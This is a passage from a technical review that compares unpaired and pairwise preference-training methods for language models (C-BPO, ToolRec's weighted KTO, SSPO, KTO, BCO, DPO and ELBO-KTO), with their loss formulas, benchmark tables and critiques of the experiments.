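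$$\mathcal{L}^+_{\text{own}} + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\max\big(0,\ \mathcal{L}^-_{\text{others}} - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}^-_{\text{own}}\big)$$

Without the maximum, the loss would have no lower bound, because the subtracted term grows without limit as the user's own texts become more probable.

At the start of training, when all scores are equal, the correction only multiplies every weight by $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is the same as raising the learning rate. It matters later, when the maximum reaches zero and training stops pushing down other people's texts. If the offset is midway between the two groups and scores are equal within each group, this happens once the groups' scores differ by about 1.3 for $\alpha = 0.4$, or about 2.2 for $\alpha = 0.2$. Plain cross-entropy never stops pushing these texts down, although the push weakens.

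Ma and colleagues tested C-BPO on five writing tasks. They measured ROUGE-1, which counts the words the model's text shares with what the user wrote. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

| Task | Fine-tuning on own texts | KTO | BCO | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.378 | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.398 |
| Reviews | 0.319 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.353 |
| Topic writing | 0.278 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.291 |
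| News headlines | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| Paper titles | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.539 |

KTO and BCO scored below plain fine-tuning on every task, so uncorrected bad labels did more harm than good. C-BPO scored highest on all five tasks. When the other users were chosen for their similarity to the target user, the best $\alpha$ was higher, as the theory predicts. Ma and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ from embeddings of the users' histories, and concede that results are sensitive to it. Their method also needs access to other people's raw texts, which privacy rules may forbid. The scores measure word overlap with a reference text, which is only a rough sign of quality, so they don't show whether the users would have preferred C-BPO's output.

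### Weighted clicks in a phone assistant

Real click data are rarer in published work. In *ToolRec*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to suggest follow-up requests in Xiaobu, OPPO's phone assistant, which has over 150 million monthly users. If a user asks about a slow phone, for example, the model might suggest "Clear device cache", which runs a system tool when tapped. A set of suggestions counts as good if the user clicks any of them and as bad otherwise.

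Pairs were impractical because the same conversation almost never occurs twice, so they used KTO with a weight for each example. One part of the weight depends on the user's click-through rate $u$, the share of suggestions that the user clicks:

$$w_{\text{user}} = 1 \mp 0.25\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{u-0.07}{s_u}\right)$$

Here $s_u$ measures the spread of click-through rates. The minus sign applies to clicked examples and the plus sign to unclicked ones, so a click from someone who rarely clicks counts for more, and a non-click from that person counts for less.

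The other part favours system tools. A clicked suggestion that runs a tool gets a weight between 1 and 2.25, depending on how popular the tool is. An unclicked one gets a weight of 0, so training ignores it. All other examples get 1. ToolRec then takes the larger of the two weights for clicked examples and the smaller for unclicked ones.

This way of combining them cancels the user rule for frequent clickers. The formula gives their clicks a weight below 1 and their missing clicks a weight above 1, but the maximum and minimum bring both back to 1, so only the adjustments for people who rarely click remain. Ignoring unclicked tool suggestions also means that the model never learns from a bad one, which suits a company that wants more tool use but may not suit users.

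Luo and colleagues compared four models for a week in April 2026, each on 5% of the assistant's traffic. A judge model rated the relevance of 1,000 sets of suggestions from each model.

| Model | Clicks | Click-through rate | Relevant suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,063,499 | 30.95% | 97.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 1,069,529 | 30.98% | 95.9% |
| KTO | 1,100,807 | 31.67% | 95.6% |
| ToolRec | 1,113,871 | 31.98% | 95.7% |

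ToolRec raised clicks by 4.74% and the click-through rate by 3.32% over the untrained model, while relevance fell by 1.44%. The fall in relevance is within the margin of error for samples of 1,000, though relevance fell by a similar amount in all three trained models. Ordinary KTO accounts for about three-quarters of the gain in clicks, and the weights add only 1.2% to clicks.

In a second test the following week, with 2% of traffic per model, the full method got 8.2% more clicks than ordinary KTO. The large difference between the two weeks suggests considerable chance variation in traffic, and Luo and colleagues report no confidence intervals. Still, they tested the method live with real users and no paired feedback, which few other studies in this area have done.

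### Labelling single responses with a few pairs

A developer may have a small set of preference pairs and a much larger set of unlabelled responses. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) introduces SSPO, which uses the pairs to label the rest. SSPO trains on the pairs with the SimPO loss and uses the distributions of length-normalised scores for chosen and rejected responses to find the threshold that misclassifies the fewest. It then labels each unlabelled response good if it scores above the threshold and bad if it scores below.

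SSPO's loss on the unpaired responses is cross-entropy with the threshold as the offset. This is close to an unpaired version of SimPO, except that the labels come from the model instead of people. Training starts with the pairs alone and gradually shifts towards the unpaired responses. It also keeps updating the threshold, with a moving average to smooth out differences between batches.

Every such label matches the model's current score, so each update pushes that score further in the same direction. Only the pairs can correct a mistaken preference. With length-normalised scores, a shared threshold also favours predictable text, as any shared offset does.

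Lee and colleagues support the approach with a theorem about when a threshold can separate chosen from rejected responses perfectly. It assumes that the scores in each group are independent draws from one distribution, that extreme scores are at least as rare as in a Gaussian distribution, and that chosen responses have the higher mean. Let $\mu_w$ and $\mu_l$ be the two means, $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_l$ the spreads, and $n$ the number of pairs. If a threshold lies $t_1$ above $\mu_l$ and $t_2$ below $\mu_w$, and

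$$n\left(e^{-t_1^2/2\sigma_l^2} + e^{-t_2^2/2\sigma_w^2}\right) \le \alpha$$

then it separates all the pairs' chosen responses from all the rejected ones with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

The condition is very strict. With 611 pairs, equal spreads and $\alpha = 0.05$, the two means must be about nine standard deviations apart, and with 6,113 pairs about ten. Real scores overlap heavily, especially early in training, as Lee and colleagues' plots show. The theorem also covers only the paired responses, not unlabelled ones from a different source. In practice SSPO doesn't need perfect separation, because some threshold always gives the fewest errors, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the labels will be accurate.

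The main experiments used 1% or 10% of UltraFeedback's pairs (611 or 6,113). SSPO also used 20,786 unlabelled responses from UltraChat, a dataset of conversations for fine-tuning. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral 7B, 1% | Mistral 7B, 10% | Llama 8B, 1% | Llama 8B, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0% | 18.0% | 12.1% | 13.0% |
| SimPO | 13.2% | 18.1% | 14.3% | 13.0% |
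| KTO | 16.4% | 18.8% | 14.4% | 16.7% |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% | 14.8% | 20.7% |

With Mistral, SSPO trained on 1% of the pairs did better than any other method trained on 10%. With Llama and 1% of the pairs, it had almost no lead. The four methods had nearly the same MT-Bench scores on both models.

The details of the method seem to matter little. Keeping an equal weight on paired and unlabelled data throughout training lowered Mistral's win rate by only 0.7 points. The win rate also stayed above 25% when the assumed share of good responses among unlabelled responses was changed from 0.5 to 0.1 or 0.9.

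SSPO's advantage could therefore come largely from the additional text. Simply fine-tuning on the UltraChat responses alongside the pairs would show how much the good and bad labels contribute, but none of the runs did this. Lee and colleagues' example fits this explanation. When asked how to sew on a button, the KTO model gave two unhelpful sentences, while the SSPO model wrote a numbered guide much like one in the UltraChat data.

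## Results of single-label and pairwise training compared

Pairs usually give cleaner comparisons than single labels but less data. How much cleaner depends on how much ratings vary between prompts.

### The statistical advantage of pairs

Think of a rating as the sum of three parts:

$$R = q + u + \varepsilon$$

Here $q$ is the quality of the response, $u$ the effect of the prompt and $\varepsilon$ the rater's noise. The prompt effect is high on easy prompts, where almost any answer gets a good rating, and low on hard ones. Suppose the prompt effect has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise 0.5.

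A developer wants to know how much users value a worked example in an explanation. If two responses to the same prompt differ in this way, the prompt effect is the same in both ratings and cancels when the developer subtracts one from the other. With responses to two different prompts, it doesn't cancel. The variances of the two differences are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{same prompt:}\quad & 2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.5\\
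\text{different prompts:}\quad & 2 \times (1^2 + 0.5^2) = 2.5
\end{aligned}$$

The unpaired difference has five times the variance of the paired difference, so the developer needs five times as many comparisons to measure the value of an example with the same precision. Reaching a standard error of 0.05 takes 200 pairs or 1,000 unpaired comparisons.

When all prompts share one offset, training favours answers to easy prompts over equally good answers to hard ones. Over many prompts, these errors average out if worked examples are equally common in answers to easy and hard prompts. If worked examples are more common in answers to easy prompts, training will reinforce them partly because the prompts were easy, and more data won't remove this bias.

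Predicting each prompt's difficulty reduces the gap. DRO's value network and BCO's prompt classifier are attempts to make this prediction. A predictor that explains half the variance between prompts lowers the unpaired variance from 2.5 to 1.5, and one that explains 90% lowers it to 0.7, which is 1.4 times the paired variance.

Pairing also discards data. In this example, pairs give a more precise estimate than single labels when more than a fifth of responses belong to a usable pair. HelpSteer2 is far above that threshold, with about 71% of its prompts remaining after ties are removed. Hardly any prompt in a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels has two labelled responses, so such a log falls far below the threshold.

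The same factor of five applies to cost. If both kinds of label are equally noisy, two single labels are better value than a pair when they cost less than a fifth as much. Users' labels cost almost nothing, but they are probably noisier than trained annotators' labels. If the users' noise had a standard deviation of 1, the unpaired variance would be 4, eight times the variance of the annotators' pairs.

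Comparisons also leave out how much better the winner is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm can reliably find the model people like best from comparisons alone. Suppose model X's answer to a medical question gets a 5 and model Y's gets a 1, while on a birthday message Y gets a 5 and X gets a 4. Each model wins once, and only the ratings show that X is better overall. Whitfill and Slocum report that adding quality ratings to preference training improved results on Arena-Hard. This supports collecting ratings whether or not the responses come in pairs, since annotators can rate both responses in a pair.

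### KTO and DPO in 2024

In most published comparisons, DPO trains on pairs of responses, and the single-label method trains on the same responses split into individual good and bad examples.

The single-response labels in these experiments still come from comparisons. Splitting a pair rated 5 and 4 on an easy prompt labels the 4 as bad, while splitting a pair rated 2 and 1 on a hard prompt labels the 2 as good. Comparing the responses has already removed the prompt's effect from these labels, so the single-label method avoids the extra variance that real thumbs-up data would add. The experiments test whether the loss must be computed on both responses together, and they probably overstate how well the single-label method would do on labels that users gave to one response at a time.

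Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO, which trains on single-response labels, with DPO, which trains on preference pairs, using Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models of 7, 13 and 30 billion. They trained the models on a mixture of three preference datasets and used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with the target responses for supervised fine-tuning. When both methods followed supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without supervised fine-tuning, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, and about as well on the Pythia models.

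The Llama result partly reflects a failure of DPO. Without prior fine-tuning, models trained with DPO gave much longer answers, rambling and inventing entire conversations, while KTO kept the average length roughly constant.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also ran KTO on just one response from each pair to check whether it depended on having both responses to a prompt. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback. TydiQA is a multilingual question-answering test, and the average also includes a knowledge test and a programming test.

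| Method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 | 35.9 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 | 36.1 |
| KTO, both responses | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 | 39.9 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 | 39.7 |

Discarding half of the responses barely lowered KTO's average performance. School mathematics accounts for more than half of KTO's lead over DPO, so the advantage is less general than it appears from the averages.

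A repeat of the test used OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations with several replies to many prompts. Keeping one reply per prompt removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against the dataset's own. The KTO model won 63.1% of comparisons when trained on one reply per prompt and 65.2% when trained on all of them, while the DPO model won 60.0%. The 90% margins of error are nearly 4 points, so the one-reply model's lead over DPO could be due to chance.

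Human judges favoured KTO more clearly than GPT-4 did, so a bias in the GPT-4 judge doesn't seem to have created KTO's lead on this dataset. On 214 prompts, the human judges preferred KTO's answers to the dataset's 72.9% of the time and DPO's answers 62.1% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with about two-thirds of the individual human verdicts.

Tuning is a bigger problem. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained every method with DPO's default learning rate, although they found that KTO usually needs a higher one. That might have held KTO back, but DPO's defaults may not have been the best settings for DPO on each dataset either.

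Meng and colleagues tuned each method separately for their SimPO paper and got the opposite ranking. One of their starting models was almost the same as the one in the table above, a Mistral 7B fine-tuned on UltraChat, and they also trained it on UltraFeedback. These are the AlpacaEval 2 win rates without length control:

| Study | Fine-tuning only | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | 6.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
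| Meng and colleagues | 6.2% | 12.5% | 9.1% |

DPO gained 1.4 points in one study and 6.3 in the other, most likely because of differences in tuning. The two studies ran the benchmark slightly differently, but their starting models scored nearly the same.

KTO also had a lower length-controlled win rate than DPO in all four of Meng and colleagues' setups. Each of the two Instruct models wrote five new responses to every prompt, and a ranking model picked the best and worst.

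| Starting model | DPO, length-controlled | KTO, length-controlled | DPO, Arena-Hard | KTO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on UltraChat | 15.1% | 13.1% | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on UltraChat | 18.2% | 14.2% | 15.9% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3% | 33.1% | 32.6% | 26.4% |

KTO had lower win rates than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with or without length control, so answer length doesn't explain the gap. The methods scored about the same on MT-Bench. It has only 80 questions, so Meng and colleagues suspect that small differences in its scores are random. SimPO beat both KTO and DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in every setup, though later studies found that careful tuning removes most of its lead over DPO.

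All these models are now old. In later experiments, KTO has mostly trailed DPO on general chat, as Meng and colleagues found, but some single-label losses have matched DPO, and KTO has done better on some tasks.

### BCO on Llama and Qwen models

In the 2025 version of their BCO paper, Jung and colleagues compared BCO with DPO, KTO and plain cross-entropy on four models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred responses. After training, they used GPT-4o to compare the models' answers with responses from the test set. The paper plots the mean and standard deviation of the win rates over three training runs but doesn't print the values, so only the rankings can be stated with confidence.

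The preference pairs in UltraFeedback and Capybara were split in the usual way. Plain cross-entropy improved on the fine-tuned model in every case but did worse than DPO. KTO also beat the fine-tuned model and did worse than DPO in most cases. BCO performed about as well as DPO. Its win rates were higher than DPO's for the two larger models on UltraFeedback, but the differences were not statistically significant.

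In this comparison, BCO differs from plain cross-entropy only in its moving offset, so much of the deficit of separate losses seems to come from a poor neutral point. Length doesn't explain why BCO kept up with DPO, because answers were almost the same length with both methods for the one model with reported lengths. But every method used a $\beta$ of 0.1 and the same learning rate, so, as with the earlier KTO results, tuning each method separately could change the order.

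The HelpSteer2 experiment is more informative because its labels come from absolute ratings. Jung and colleagues counted a helpfulness rating of 4, the top of the scale, as good and anything lower as bad. For DPO, they marked the higher-rated response to each prompt as chosen. BCO beat DPO on all four models, while KTO beat DPO only on the two small ones.

To give the methods the same data, they used only the 7,221 pairs without ties, or 14,442 single responses, of which 38.65% were good. No prompt in this set can have two responses rated 4, so the roughly 5,580 good responses all belong to different prompts. The binary labels can therefore be compared with DPO's:

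| Ratings in the pair | Number of pairs | Labels for BCO | Effect of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 4 and a lower rating | about 5,580 | one good, one bad | raises the 4 relative to the other |
| Two different ratings below 4 | about 1,640 | both bad | raises the higher-rated one relative to the other |

For 77% of the prompts, BCO's labels were the same as those that splitting the pairs would have given. On the remaining 23%, DPO favours the better of two imperfect responses, even if they are rated 1 and 0, while BCO pushes both down. BCO's advantage may come from these prompts.

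Research on DPO's training data makes this explanation plausible. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai et al., 2025) found that improving the chosen responses consistently helped DPO, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. Performance also improved when both responses got better and the gap between them stayed the same. Pairs in which even the chosen response is poor may therefore help little.

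Other explanations are possible. Jung and colleagues balanced BCO's data by repeating good examples, so BCO trained on each good response about 1.6 times as often as DPO did. They also trained for seven passes over the data, following the HelpSteer2 paper's recipe, and did not report a separate search for each method. Separating these effects would require training DPO with repeated good examples or without the poor pairs.

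KTO's result on HelpSteer2 is less reliable. According to the paper, the weight $\lambda_U$ on bad examples was 1.58. Bad examples were already the majority, so this would give them 2.5 times the total weight of the good ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good ones at least equal weight. The setting may be a misprint for $\lambda_D$, but if it isn't, it put KTO at a serious disadvantage.

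Removing ties also makes the experiment a poor guide for developers choosing between the two methods. Single-label training could have used the tied responses, which is one of its main advantages. But removing them also excluded prompts with two responses rated 4, which a shared offset handles badly. Including the ties would test both the benefit of the extra data and the harm from omitting the partition term.

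### Unpaired training of diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start with a response made entirely of blanks and fill in tokens over several steps, often many at once, rather than generating text from left to right. This makes it impractical to calculate the exact log-probability of a response, which the DPO, KTO and BCO losses all require.

Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, adapt KTO to such models by estimating the log-probability. For a response of $L$ tokens, they hide $l$ tokens at random, ask the model to predict them from the rest, and compute

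$$\frac{L}{l}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid \text{visible tokens}, x)$$

If the model gives 50 hidden tokens of a 200-token response a total log-probability of −40, the estimate for the whole response is −40 × 200/50 = −160. Averaged over random choices of $l$, the number of hidden tokens, and of which tokens to hide, the estimate is a lower bound on the true log-probability. ELBO-KTO replaces the log-ratio with the difference between the trained model's estimate and the reference model's.

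ELBO-KTO also replaces KTO's reference point with the average estimated log-ratio of the labelled responses in the batch. With equal numbers of good and bad examples, this average is the same as the midpoint that BCO tracks, except that ELBO-KTO doesn't smooth it over time. Compared with a reference point of zero, the batch average raised the win rate by 5.3 to 9.3 points at three settings of $\beta$ and the learning rate, so the choice of reference point matters for a saturating loss too.

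Jindal and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct separately on UltraFeedback and on kto-mix-14k, a smaller dataset of good and bad examples, and tested each version on held-out prompts from its own dataset. GPT-4o mini compared the answers with those of the original model. For comparison, they also tested LLaDA-1.5, which other researchers had trained on pairs with a version of DPO, and the datasets' own responses.

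| Answers | Win rate, kto-mix-14k | Win rate, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO-KTO | 65.9% | 62.3% |
| LLaDA-1.5, trained on pairs | 57.2% | 60.3% |
| Good responses in the dataset | 70.1% | 61.6% |
| Bad responses in the dataset | 47.3% | 40.0% |

A second judge model gave ELBO-KTO similar win rates of 63.8% and 62.2%. The improvement over the starting model is therefore fairly secure, though both judges are OpenAI models and may share biases. They judged each pair of answers in both orders, which removes the effect of position but not of length. Even if the judges favoured long answers, training didn't cause a large loss of ability, since accuracy on school mathematics rose from 79.5% to 82.8% and scores on four other benchmarks changed by less than a point.

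The comparison with LLaDA-1.5 doesn't show that single labels beat pairs, because the training data were not comparable, as Jindal and colleagues acknowledge. LLaDA-1.5's developers used about 350,000 pairs from a different source, while the ELBO-KTO model was trained on the same kind of prompts as the test. The accuracy of the probability estimates also had a large effect on the results. In slides for a workshop at ICLR 2026, Jindal and colleagues report that ELBO-KTO's win rate on kto-mix-14k was 57.0% with two random samples per response, 62.5% with four and 65.9% with eight. With two samples, its apparent lead over LLaDA-1.5 disappears. A fair test would train the DPO version on the same responses with the same number of samples.

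### An independent comparison from 2026

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared training methods without setting out to promote any of them. They trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, on one kind of prompt and tested them on another. For KTO, they split the preference pairs used for DPO into single labelled responses.

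In the summarisation task, the models learned from Reddit posts and then summarised news articles. Karouzos and colleagues also tried a second training set, which labelled a stronger model's summaries of news articles as good and the original reference summaries as bad. GPT-5 nano compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. The table shows win rates for Llama after supervised fine-tuning on the matching data, followed by DPO or KTO.

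| Training data | Method | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences on Reddit posts | DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Human preferences on Reddit posts | KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% |
| Stronger model's news summaries | Fine-tuning only | 95.7% | 83.4% |
| Stronger model's news summaries | DPO | 95.8% | 78.5% |
| Stronger model's news summaries | KTO | 95.4% | 83.0% |

With human preferences, DPO was clearly ahead on both kinds of text. With the stronger model's summaries, KTO did better than DPO on news but no better than plain fine-tuning. The bad examples may have added little here because the good ones were so much better.

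Summaries in the second set also lost variety, despite high win rates. About 10% of the DPO model's summaries followed one template, beginning with "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of the human ones, and the judge did not penalise this. A raw win rate can also favour a method that changes the length of the summaries, so the size of the gap between DPO and KTO is uncertain.

When models trained on engineering questions were tested on cooking questions, the differences between methods were small. Most models trained without a stronger model's answers won about 60% of comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues found that the judge of these comparisons agreed with people 62 to 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

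KTO did best on safety. Models trained on responses to prompts about cybercrime were tested on prompts about violence, and an automated filter checked their answers for unsafe content. When OLMo had no prior fine-tuning, 76.5% of its answers were safe after KTO, compared with 58.1% after DPO. When OLMo had first been fine-tuned on a stronger model's safe answers, further training with DPO lowered the share from 95.6% to 63.1%, while with KTO it stayed above 95%.

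Karouzos and colleagues suggest that KTO's separate labels might explain its advantage on safety, but they did not test this. The label "good" only meant that a response was safer than the other one, so a "good" response could still be unsafe. The filter also counts a useless answer as safe, so some of KTO's advantage might come from its models being less helpful. The filter doesn't compare two responses, so the safety result avoids the usual bias of judge models towards longer answers.

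*Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) reports a smaller independent test, which compared DPO, SimPO, KTO and two other methods on emotional support conversations. For KTO, it split the pairs into single responses and removed duplicates. All the methods worked, and some did better than DPO. The ranking is again uncertain, because the other methods used DPO's training settings except for method-specific ones such as $\beta$.

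### Soft targets and binarised labels

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of soft targets. KTO, BCO and ELBO-KTO all trained on good and bad labels. In the HelpSteer2 experiment, BCO gave responses rated 3 and 0 the same target, so its lead over DPO doesn't depend on a graded scale. PRO used binary labels when it matched its results on pairs, and the experiment on toxicity scales used DPO.

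Finer labels may not even help. *When Less Is More* (2025) finds that reducing graded comparisons to a simple choice of winner can significantly improve estimates of the true ranking. This result concerns ranking items from paired comparisons, and applying a cut-off to a single rating loses different information. Still, researchers should test whether graded labels help instead of assuming they do.

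Researchers could also use HelpSteer2's ratings to test how much the lack of pairs affects performance. They could train one model on both responses to 5,000 prompts and another on one response to each of 10,000 prompts, using the same loss and a soft target from each rating. Both models would learn from 10,000 ratings, but only the first would see two responses to the same prompt. Training with DPO on the first set would measure the additional benefit of comparing the responses directly. Repeating the runs with binarised ratings would separate the effect of soft targets from that of pairing.

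### When each kind of training is the better choice

Pairwise training is the safer default when a developer can collect two or more responses to each prompt. Its advantage is greatest when prompts vary widely in difficulty, the differences between responses are clear, and the chosen response is good in its own right. The evidence for pairwise training is strongest in chat and summarisation, where tuned DPO has usually beaten KTO.

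Single labels are the better choice when most prompts have only one response, as in a log of users' feedback. Generating a second response to form pairs doesn't necessarily help. Pan and colleagues analysed a simplified form of DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the model being trained keeps generating the rejected ones. They found that it amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. A developer who pairs each thumbs-up response with a fresh sample, without asking anyone to compare the two, may therefore gain little over fine-tuning. This procedure also can't use the thumbs-down labels.

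A single-label loss is also worth trying when absolute quality matters more than relative quality. If both responses to a prompt are dangerous, a preference pair only shows which is less dangerous, while separate ratings can mark both as bad. The labels must come from a rating or safety check on each response, because splitting a preference pair into two labels would still label one of them good.

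KTO's saturating loss may help when labels are noisy, but BCO has done better than KTO in comparisons with DPO on recent chat models. With either method, good examples need enough total weight. Jindal and colleagues found that removing good examples hurt much more than removing bad ones, even after they adjusted the weights.

Many datasets contain both single-response labels and pairwise comparisons. A developer could use a pairwise loss where two responses have clearly different ratings, and a single-response loss for ties and for prompts with only one response. SSPO has a similar structure, but the model labels the unpaired responses. Using people's ratings for those responses instead would keep the cleaner comparisons without discarding the rest of the data.
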